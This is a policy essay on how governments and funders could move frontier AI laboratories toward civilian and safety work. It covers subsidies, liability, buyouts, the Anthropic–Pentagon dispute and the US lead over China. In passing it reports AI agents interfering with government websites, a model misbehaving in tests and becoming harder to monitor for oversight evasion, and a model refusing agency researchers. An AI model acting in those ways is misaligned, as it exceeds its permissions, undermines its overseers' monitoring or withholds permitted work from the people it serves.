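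European politicians often talk of a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries have shared since 1954. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a serious version would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. So far the European Commission has put €107 million into a pilot called RAISE, which links existing research groups. It also plans up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and hopes private investors will provide much of the money. Those investors will want paying customers, so most of the capacity could go to ordinary commercial work unless the Commission reserves a share for research.

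| Programme | Money committed or planned | Early results |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (US) | More than $320 million announced in December 2025, and a $293 million call for proposals in March 2026 | 24 agreements and a list of 26 scientific and technical challenges by February 2026 |
| National AI Research Resource pilot (US) | Up to $35 million over five years for an operations centre, plus donated computing time | More than 400 research teams served by mid-2025 |
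| Isambard-AI (UK) | £225 million | In full operation since July 2025 |
| Alignment Project (UK) | £27 million | Grants to 60 projects in eight countries |
| RAISE pilot (EU) | €107 million | Launched in November 2025 |
| AI gigafactories (EU) | €20 billion planned, public and private | 76 expressions of interest by June 2025 |

Most of these early results are grants, agreements and machines. Scientific findings take longer, and the alignment grants are too new to judge. The funding is also small compared with company spending, and the entire Alignment Project costs less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a day. Public funding can still matter where the main shortage is of people and tests, as it seems to be in alignment, but it can't replace a shift inside the laboratories.

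### China's targets for diffusion

China's government has concentrated on getting existing AI into use. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" policy, which covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The policy aims for adoption of AI devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Ministries and provinces then write their own plans, and several cities give small firms vouchers for computing power.

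For comparison, 36.5% of Chinese people were using generative AI in June 2025, according to official figures. The comparison is loose because the policy doesn't define adoption. A phone with a built-in assistant might count even if its owner never uses the assistant. Local officials whose careers depend on meeting the target have a strong incentive to count generously.

China's policy gives officials, state companies and schools a clear signal to adopt AI, which no American programme does on that scale. But an overall target counts a bank in Shanghai, which would adopt AI anyway, the same as a clinic in rural Gansu. A target for the share of rural clinics using a tested diagnostic tool would be a much better measure of adoption that wouldn't have happened without the policy.

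AI Plus also does nothing to slow frontier research, and wider use brings developers revenue and data that they can use to build stronger models. A government could copy the policy without redirecting any resources from the frontier AI race.

### What Washington asked of laboratories in 2026

In 2026, the US government used none of its stronger powers to redirect a frontier laboratory towards civilian or safety work. Its two main requests were voluntary.

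Trump's order of 2 June asked developers to give the government access to certain models before anyone else outside the company. R&D World (2026) reports that the window is "up to 30 days" before release to other trusted partners. The administration uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers, so a model that was dangerous only in biology might not be reviewed.

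An earlier draft had a 90-day review window. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks called to say it would slow American laboratories, according to R&D World. Their objection had some basis. The median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases was 49 days in 2026, by one tracker's count, down from about 170 in 2023. A laboratory could often have finished its next model before a 90-day review of the last one ended.

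Even voluntary reviews can have some effect, as when OpenAI split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after officials assessed it. But an early look at a model only lets the government see what the laboratory has built, and doesn't move any chips or staff to other work.

The September accord is even less demanding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the short text, under which laboratories should follow safety protocols and have internal teams monitor their progress. The White House didn't answer when AP asked how it would check compliance. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out that the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden at least included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports.

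Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force", whose members include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. He said its job was to keep the United States dominant in AI, so it is unlikely to support pacing. The White House was firmer after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had interfered with government websites. It said that notifying the government and fixing such problems was "not optional", which suggests that officials can make demands when they feel directly threatened.

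### Who should decide where the resources go

The best argument for government direction is legitimacy. Voters should have some say if AI laboratories are about to decide how quickly diseases get cured or whose networks get defended. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, made a related point to AP when he questioned whether company-appointed evaluators are the right people to make decisions with such broad social consequences. In Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, lawyers at Jones Walker take a similar argument seriously in the military case, where Congress, the courts and the chain of command provide accountability. They also say the threat to make a company redesign its model is probably the most expansive regulation of AI in American history, and that it came from an administration that had promised to deregulate.

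Governments can also coordinate in ways that companies can't. If all the laboratories move a tenth of their research compute to safety work together, none falls behind. The Institute for Progress argues that only elected leaders have the legitimacy and power to organise such a shift across companies, agencies and markets. An agency could also match spare chips with hospitals and biologists who need them. When the Army was trying to give away Fort Detrick, nobody had the job of matching it with users.

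The Institute also says the US government isn't ready, because it lacks institutions that can follow the technical work, advise leaders on how to respond or carry out a plan to move resources. Officials who don't understand the work may order things that sound impressive and achieve little. The Trump administration's use of the DPA for fuel is a warning, since experts in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* doubted that $150 million for refineries would lower prices, because American refineries had no spare capacity and world markets set the price of oil. Money for alignment research could be limited in a similar way by the shortage of people able to judge the results.

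Misuse is a more serious worry, and the evidence comes from the DPA. In 2025 Congress put $1 billion into the act's fund without specifying its purpose in the law. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes how the administration spent some of it in the weeks before the midterm elections. It gave $42 million to a gas pipeline supported by a Republican congressman in a close race, and announced power-line money alongside another who was potentially vulnerable. The vice president announced help for a Texas refinery while campaigning for the party's Senate candidate. This doesn't prove that politics decided the awards, since the administration favoured such projects everywhere and had earlier offered up to $425 million to coal plants in several states. But nothing in the appropriation stopped officials from calling almost any of these projects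 national defence.

Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have used the law to subsidise industries they favour. According to Lawfare, a senator said the Defense Department had also used the act to justify taking shares in companies, although the act doesn't mention shares. A president with the same freedom over frontier compute could reward friendly laboratories, punish critical ones or present surveillance as a safety programme.

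Government direction can also slow the spread of existing AI. If the government reserves a tenth of a laboratory's chips when demand already exceeds supply, other customers get less, and small businesses and clinics are the first to face higher prices. The Institute for Progress therefore wants any policy to avoid slowing that spread. Taking the chips from training runs instead of from serving customers would solve much of this problem, but an order would have to require this explicitly, and the laboratory would have a strong incentive to do the opposite.

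These objections apply much more strongly to orders than to grants and contracts. The Alignment Project uses published criteria and outside experts to choose its projects, and a researcher who dislikes the terms can decline the money. An official who funds a bad project wastes only the grant money, but a president who misdirects a laboratory's chips could do far greater damage that is harder to see. On this evidence, governments should rely mainly on buying and funding specific work, and give CAISI enough technical staff to choose it well. Laboratories could coordinate through sponsored agreements. Compulsory allocation is worth keeping for an emergency, such as a fast-moving cyberattack on hospitals, with a short time limit, a named civilian use and prompt court review.

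## Commercial obstacles and how to pay for the change

A grant or contract will redirect a frontier laboratory only if accepting it leaves the laboratory better off than continuing as before. In 2026, continuing looks very lucrative. Anthropic earned more between July and September than in the whole first half of the year, and it has signed contracts on the assumption of further growth.

### Why the newest model matters so much

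Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use. Usage fees made up about $3.8 billion of the company's $4.6 billion revenue in 2025, and subscriptions the rest, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Five customers provided roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many customers can cut their spending at any time. A customer that finds a better model elsewhere can therefore move its work there almost at once.

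The reported figures divide revenue by customer and sales channel, so they don't show how much the newest models bring in, but the third quarter of 2026 gives some indication. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% to $16.8 billion that quarter, after more than doubling in the previous one. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown largely on a period when users disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, although others attribute it to a summer dip in demand. If he is right, a few months with a slightly weaker product cost Anthropic several billion dollars in expected sales.

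Falling behind would be a particular problem for Anthropic because Amazon and Google handled 47% of its sales in 2025, keeping about 16 cents of each dollar. Either company could keep a dissatisfied Claude customer by offering its own models instead.

Anthropic also has to pay for computing power it ordered in advance. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), its agreement with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. That is $37 billion a year, more than Anthropic earned from all its customers in the first nine months of 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that computing and infrastructure took 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier. The share fell because revenue grew even faster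 than these costs, and it would rise again if revenue stalled.

### What investors expect

Investors have reacted sharply to doubts about Anthropic's growth. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that, shortly before the company's public filing, some investors cut their valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week after seeing some of its financial details. A chief executive who gives up revenue for safety has to expect questions from these investors.

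Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced a six-week delay, WSOC-TV reported. At the least, this shows that a company can announce a delay without its share price collapsing.

One day of trading proves little more than that. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and Scripps News puts the company's value at $2 trillion on its first day and around $1.3 trillion soon afterwards. A price that unsteady can jump for many reasons. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in its prospectus, and Amodei's essay also proposed laws that might restrain its competitors. The rise added nearly $200 billion to the company's value, more than twenty times what Anthropic earns in six weeks, so investors were probably responding to something besides the delay. A proper test would cover more than one delay and compare Anthropic's shares with those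 of other AI companies on the same days.

### Rivals, open models and the chatbot

A laboratory that stopped competing would lose customers to open models as well as to its American rivals. In September, Mozilla estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed American models by just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Customers could therefore get similar quality from a downloaded model within about half a year, paying only for computing power.

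Some investors think customers are more loyal than this. Jenny Xiao, a venture capitalist who used to work at OpenAI, told the Financial Times that the company's advantage now lies in the habits of its hundreds of millions of users. If so, OpenAI could withstand a longer delay than Anthropic, whose business customers pay for what they use and compare models closely.

Competition also affects how a laboratory divides its resources. In early 2026, ten current and former employees described how OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, reports that researchers must apply to senior executives for computing credits. Those working on subjects other than language models often got none, or too few to test an idea. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president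 of research, left after executives rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, according to people close to him.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term research still received most of the company's compute. Both sides could be right, because long-term research on language models can leave little compute for anything else. Chen's example was the effort to build an automated researcher, which advocates of pacing want to slow. A safety team that must compete for the same credits each quarter is likely to lose them whenever a rival releases a better chatbot, so its compute needs to be reserved by contract.

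### A decision rule

A simple rule shows how large a payment would have to be. A company that cares only about profit will shift to civilian or safety work when

civilian profit + subsidy ≥ frontier profit − (chance of an accident × the company's own loss from it)

Suppose frontier work would earn a company $10 billion a year and civilian work $6 billion. The company thinks frontier work carries a 2% chance of an accident that would cost it $50 billion. Its expected loss is $1 billion, so frontier work is worth $9 billion and the company needs a subsidy of $3 billion to switch. If the accident would cost it $200 billion, the expected loss is $4 billion and it needs no subsidy.

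The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Subsidy needed |
|---|---|
| The original example | $3 billion |
| An accident would cost the company $200 billion | None |
| The company puts the chance of an accident at 0.5% | $3.75 billion |
| Cheap open models cut its civilian profit to $4 billion | $5 billion |
| Rivals slow down too, which raises its civilian profit to $8 billion | $1 billion |
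| A rival would run the same risk in its place, and an accident would hurt it just as much | $4 billion |

The last two rows show why laboratories keep asking for rules that bind everyone. A company that steps back alone loses more than it would if its competitors did the same, and stepping back may not even protect it from the accident.

The rule leaves out harm to everyone outside the company. If the accident in the original example would cost the public $1 trillion, the expected public loss is $20 billion a year, and paying $3 billion to avoid it would be well worth it. The company would ignore that $20 billion unless somebody made the company pay for it.

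### Why markets can choose the wrong research

Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) examines how externalities affect the kind of research companies do, as well as the amount. The paper also attributes distorted research to differences in markup, the amount by which a price exceeds the cost of production. Companies do too much research on products with high markups, even when products with lower markups would do more good.

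In medicine, preventing disease usually earns much less than treating it. Bristol-Myers Squibb charged $120,000 for a course of a melanoma drug that extended life by about four months. Acemoglu estimates that the best ratio of curative to preventive technology would be about 45% of the ratio that the market produces. Correcting this would bring gains worth 5 to 6% of health care consumption. Companies and scientists also respond weakly to need. When the burden of a disease in a country rose by 1%, research on that disease in that country rose by only about 0.11%.

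In his energy estimates, the best policy depends heavily on whose losses are counted. If he counts only damage to the United States, the best ratio of dirty to clean car technology is about half the actual ratio. Once he includes damage to the whole world, the best policy is to stop almost all innovation in fossil fuels.

Acemoglu urges "ample caution" about these numbers. He also thinks companies are better than officials at choosing individual projects, so he wants governments to correct measurable distortions and leave the choice of projects to companies. Measuring them is harder in AI than in energy. Economists have spent decades estimating the damage from a tonne of carbon, while informed people disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe by a factor of a hundred or more. Governments can be more confident about markups, since work such as open-source repair clearly offers no markup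 to attract companies.

### When cheaper compute helps and when it hurts

Giving laboratories cheap computing power seems an obvious way to pay for safety research, but it can backfire. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who race to build a powerful system and divide their compute between performance and safety. A developer with better performance is more likely to win, and a disaster hurts all of them. The amounts of performance and safety are

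performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Here A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves results. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. "Safety" means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety value of 9 means nine-to-one odds, or a 90% chance, of avoiding one.

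If α and β are both 0.5 and cheaper chips let a developer use four times as much compute for each purpose, its performance doubles. If θ is 0.5, its safety value rises from 9 to 12.7, which means a 93% chance of avoiding disaster. If θ is 2, the value falls to 4.5, which means an 82% chance. In general, when identical developers all get cheaper compute, safety improves if θ is less than α/β and falls if θ is greater.

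Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier models, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra misbehaved in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for the earlier Sol. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor when OpenAI tested its ability to evade oversight.

A government could also subsidise a single developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy makes safety almost certain, because the other developers can't keep up and the winner no longer has to cut corners. A smaller subsidy may just intensify the race. When θ is moderately high, a limited subsidy does more good if it goes to the leading developer. When θ is very high, it is better to subsidise nobody.

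Subsidizing the most careful company doesn't always improve safety either. It works if that company thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the two companies' views are close, the subsidy can reduce safety.

Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of numbers but did not prove them mathematically. Their model also assumes that nobody enters or leaves the race and that the prize has a fixed value. A real laboratory earns more from a better model even without rivals, so a huge subsidy might not persuade it to relax. Still, the model gives a good reason to avoid cutting the price of compute for all uses. A subsidy should pay for chips reserved for named safety work, on top of what the laboratory already spends.

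### Matching remedies to obstacles

| Obstacle | Possible remedy | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay most for the newest model | A purchase guarantee or prize | Makes civilian work more profitable |
| Product teams take compute from research | A subsidy tied to reserved chips | Pays for work that would lose an internal contest |
| Outsiders bear most of the harm | Liability | Raises the company's expected loss |
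| The company has signed long compute contracts | A buyout | Takes over payments that it can't escape |
| Rivals and open models catch up | Rules for every developer | Makes it cheaper for each company to slow down |
| Investors expect growth | Legal duties to the public | Lets directors accept a lower profit |

### Purchase guarantees and prizes

With an advance purchase guarantee, a buyer promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet and owes nothing if nobody delivers it. The best-known example began in 2009, when five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in children. Manufacturers agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and the donors paid extra on the early doses to help cover the cost of factories.

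The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the results in 2020. Companies had developed three vaccines, and more than 150 million children had received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. But Pfizer and GSK were already far along in developing their vaccines in 2009, and Médecins Sans Frontières complained that the subsidy was too generous to the two companies. The guarantee probably did more to expand production and speed up delivery than to start new research.

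A similar guarantee would suit software repair. A fund could offer, say, $20,000 for each serious open-source flaw, paid only after someone fixes it and major users confirm they have patched it. Clearing Anthropic's backlog of 4,458 reported flaws would then cost about $89 million. The guarantee would suit alignment research much less well, because a buyer can't easily describe a discovery that nobody has made.

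A prize pays the best entrant and can attract people the buyer has never heard of. From 2023 to 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest for AI systems that repair software. In the final, the teams' systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and fixed 43. They also found 18 real ones. The winning team received $4 million, which is a lot for a university team, but Anthropic spends as much on compute and infrastructure in about two hours. Prizes are therefore better at attracting outsiders than at changing a frontier laboratory's plans.

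### Liability

Making a company pay for the harm it causes raises the last term in the decision rule and costs taxpayers nothing. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If an accident caused $10 trillion of damage, Anthropic's shareholders would lose at most their $1.3 trillion stake, or 13% of the damage. In 1957 Congress deliberately lowered this limit for nuclear operators by capping their liability. Compulsory insurance would help by turning a remote loss into a yearly bill, but insurers have little data to price an AI catastrophe.

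Liability can also discourage useful work. In the 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine drove several American manufacturers out of the business. In 1986, Congress set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured children. If AI laboratories faced heavy liability for every error, they might likewise stop working with hospitals before they stopped competing to build frontier models. A law meant to redirect them should put the heaviest liability on training and using the most dangerous models, and less on approved public-interest work.

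### Buying companies out

Governments sometimes pay companies to stop doing something harmful. In 2020 Germany promised the energy company RWE €2.6 billion, and its competitor LEAG up to €1.75 billion, to stop burning lignite, a dirty form of coal, by 2038. Critics argued that rising carbon prices would have closed many of the plants anyway. Two years later RWE agreed to finish by 2030 for the same money, which suggests that Germany had originally agreed to pay for a very slow exit.

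A government could not realistically buy a whole frontier laboratory for over $1 trillion, but it could take over some of the laboratory's compute contracts. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic can cancel its SpaceXAI deal from 2027 with 90 days' notice. But if it did, the chips would go back to a company that trains its own frontier models, so the government would have to rent the chips itself, at up to $37 billion a year, and find enough hospitals, universities and safety researchers to use them.

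A standing offer to buy out compute contracts would also reward companies for expanding, because a laboratory that expected to sell its contracts to the government would have good reason to sign more. The offer should therefore cover only contracts signed before it was announced.

### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

Rules that bind every developer would ease the pressure from rivals, but the companies asking for them are the current leaders. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, said in the Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that the leaders were building "a wall or a moat" and giving safety as the reason. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of their request suspicious because cheap open models have begun to undercut the American companies. Max von Thun of the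 Open Markets Institute warns against a "safety cartel".

Some evidence suggests that rules can have this effect unintentionally. After the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites stopped using some of the outside companies that handled their visitors' data. Small suppliers lost the most business, and Google's share grew.

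The leaders' requests also leave them a good deal of control. The companies proposed to set their own auditing parameters and choose their own evaluators. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead CAISI, pointed out that they weren't asking for more oversight by CAISI.

Anthropic has called for regulation for years, and Amodei's proposed waiting period between models would hurt the leading companies most. David Sacks accused him of wanting a DMV for AI, a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are known for long queues. Kahn (2026) replied in Fortune that many industries thrive under safety regulation. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the companies' warnings use up political will that could have produced stronger measures.

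Motives are probably mixed, as Loke and von Thun both accept, and nobody can measure them. It is more useful to ask which companies each rule would burden. An expensive licence for every developer, or a ban on all open models, would protect the leading companies. They would get no such protection from duties that apply only above a high level of revenue, a waiting period for the most capable models, or auditors whom a public body chooses and pays. A company that supports the second group of rules deserves more credit than one that supports only the first.

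### The duties of foundations and trusts

Both Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors who accept lower profits for the sake of safety are therefore fairly well protected from lawsuits. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some investors would pay less for the shares for this reason.

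The duty allows a company to redirect its work but does little to compel it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, and they usually want more profit. Anthropic's trust elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body with no particular focus on AI safety.

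OpenAI's history is a clearer warning that a nonprofit board may be unable to enforce its decisions. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, whose legal duty was to humanity rather than investors, dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

Amodei has more confidence in reputation. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. This may well work for practices that are easy to adopt and visible to candidates, but it has yet to persuade a competitor to give up something as valuable as a lead.

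### Money promised and money spent

The largest pledge came from the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks, but set no deadline. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. At $1 billion a year, spending the full amount would take 25 years.

| Pledge | Promised | Payments known |
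|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, health and AI resilience | $25 billion | A plan to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026 |
| OpenAI's fund for American nonprofits | $50 million | $40.5 million in grants to 208 groups by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's contribution to Britain's Alignment Project | $7.5 million | Part of a fund that has awarded 60 grants |
| Anthropic, research with governments on economic disruption | $200 million | None known |
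| Anthropic, open-source security | $35 million | Credits for using AI, with no cash |

The smaller pledges have the better record so far, partly because they are easier to fulfil. Credits should count for less than their face value, since they cost the company less than that and may win it future customers. The same applies to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for giving security teams wider access to its models, which could prevent a lot of damage but mainly supplies a product that OpenAI already makes.

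Some of the promised money is for policy proposals rather than redirection. In June, Amodei wrote that Anthropic intended to give "substantial financial backing" to its proposals for a law on model testing and for helping workers displaced by AI. Money for campaigning may be well spent, but it doesn't pay for software repairs or alignment experiments.

The foundation's wealth also consists mostly of OpenAI shares. At the time of the pledge it held about 26% of the company, worth some $130 billion. If a slowdown halved the share price, the foundation would lose about $65 billion, more than twice its pledge. The people who run OpenAI's largest public-benefit fund therefore have a financial reason to want the company to keep growing. A government or donor that wants dependable funding should ask for cash in a separate account, with a date for each payment.

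## Military demand and rivalry between states

A subsidy can make civilian work worthwhile for a company, but it won't satisfy a government that wants the strongest models for its own forces or fears that a rival will build them first. Military demand and fear of China pull laboratories back towards frontier development.

### From limits to contracts

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used the company's software to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, and Meta's licence for its open Llama models excluded military work.

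Most of these limits disappeared in little more than a year. According to Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, an essay on a personal blog, Meta opened Llama to defence agencies and contractors in November 2024, and Google deleted its weapons pledge in February 2025. By that summer the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

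For a frontier laboratory, $200 million is very little money. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about four days. Dubach puts government work at roughly 2% of Anthropic's revenue and 5% of OpenAI's, compared with 92.5% at the arms maker Lockheed Martin. He expects dependence to grow, because defence contracts often run for five years or more and a model is hard to replace once it is part of a classified system. The Pentagon's request for AI and autonomous systems rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2025 to $13.4 billion in fiscal 2026. Part of the increase may be relabelling, since these technologies had no budget line of their own before.

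Defence money doesn't necessarily shrink civilian research. Dubach cites a study by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen that found a 10% rise in government-funded defence research led to a 5 to 6% rise in privately funded research in the same industry. But a frontier laboratory is short of experienced researchers and can't easily hire more, so if it assigns its best security engineers to a classified network, they won't be available for civilian work such as repairing hospital software.

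### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed over using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic accepted nearly all other military uses. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms prohibited the two disputed uses but let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits, because it couldn't see the military's prompts or change a model after delivery.

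In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing laws hadn't anticipated how much AI could reveal about Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

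Pentagon officials replied that the government should decide how to use a lawful tool and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, feared that Claude might fail or refuse during an operation. He said Anthropic had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. A commander under attack can't wait for that call, but the Pentagon could have solved the problem by buying a different model.

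| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally labels Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws |
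| 26 March | A federal judge in California temporarily blocks the president's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the two designations |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | The California judge rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |
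| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing |

Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security instead of a danger to it. Michael's emails also conflicted with the designation. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its designation letter, he wrote to Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

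### Two courts and two laws

The California judge, Rita Lin, considered a law about sabotage by an "adversary" and found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Her rulings don't oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin (2026) had already said in the March injunction that the department was free to change suppliers lawfully.

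The Washington court applied a 2018 law that covers risks from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear a refusal during an operation, partly because Claude had once refused to answer researchers at another agency. The majority didn't require a hostile motive, though the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law did.

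That earlier refusal was probably the one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which would make it weak evidence. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

Lin's order still blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was about to finish replacing Claude for classified work. Anthropic argues that the Washington ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The government answered that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court, according to *Feds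 Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

The Pentagon has not softened its position. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two limits in the California ruling.

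A laboratory that wanted to do only civilian work wouldn't mind losing the Pentagon as a customer, but it would mind losing every bank, cloud provider and manufacturer that also supplies the Pentagon. Anthropic told the California court that reinstating all the measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Lin's ruling against the boycott therefore matters more for redirection than the Washington ruling, unless officials find another way to pressure a laboratory's customers.

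OpenAI has kept some limits on military use. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's July principles, which exclude mass domestic surveillance and using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" from its defence contracts. These sound much like the limits the Pentagon rejected from Anthropic. The wording may explain why the Pentagon treated the two companies differently, since a model that picks targets for a person to approve arguably doesn't direct the weapon. In a leaked February memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor that had just won the work.

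### The argument from China

Opponents of a slowdown fear that China would use the time to overtake the United States. They think whoever first builds much stronger AI could gain a lasting advantage in espionage, weapons and economic growth. If American laboratories slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, they argue, dangerous models would still be built, but an authoritarian government would control them.

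How quickly this could happen depends on the size of the American lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that lead at about six months in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants to halt the race, so they have no reason to exaggerate how much time the United States could safely give up. Other estimates are similar.

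| Estimate | Size of the lead | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Leading American and Chinese models |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | 7 months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 | Scores of publicly known models |
| Scher and colleagues | About 6 months | A pausing United States and the nearest Chinese company |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Just over 4 months | The best open-weight models and the leading closed American ones |

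These figures are weak evidence about models that companies haven't released. They also measure the lead while both countries are working at full speed. Chinese developers learn from American publications and, if Anthropic's accusations of February 2026 are right, from millions of Claude's answers. An American slowdown would give them less to copy, so they might take longer to close the remaining gap of a few months than they took to narrow it this far.

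A simple calculation shows how much slowing a lead can bear. Suppose the lead is L months, American progress continues at a fraction s of its normal speed, and Chinese progress doesn't change. The lead then lasts

L ÷ (1 − s) months

If the United States had a seven-month lead over China and stopped frontier AI development completely, China would catch up in seven months. If it instead continued at half speed, it would keep some lead for 14 months, and at 80% of normal speed, for almost three years.

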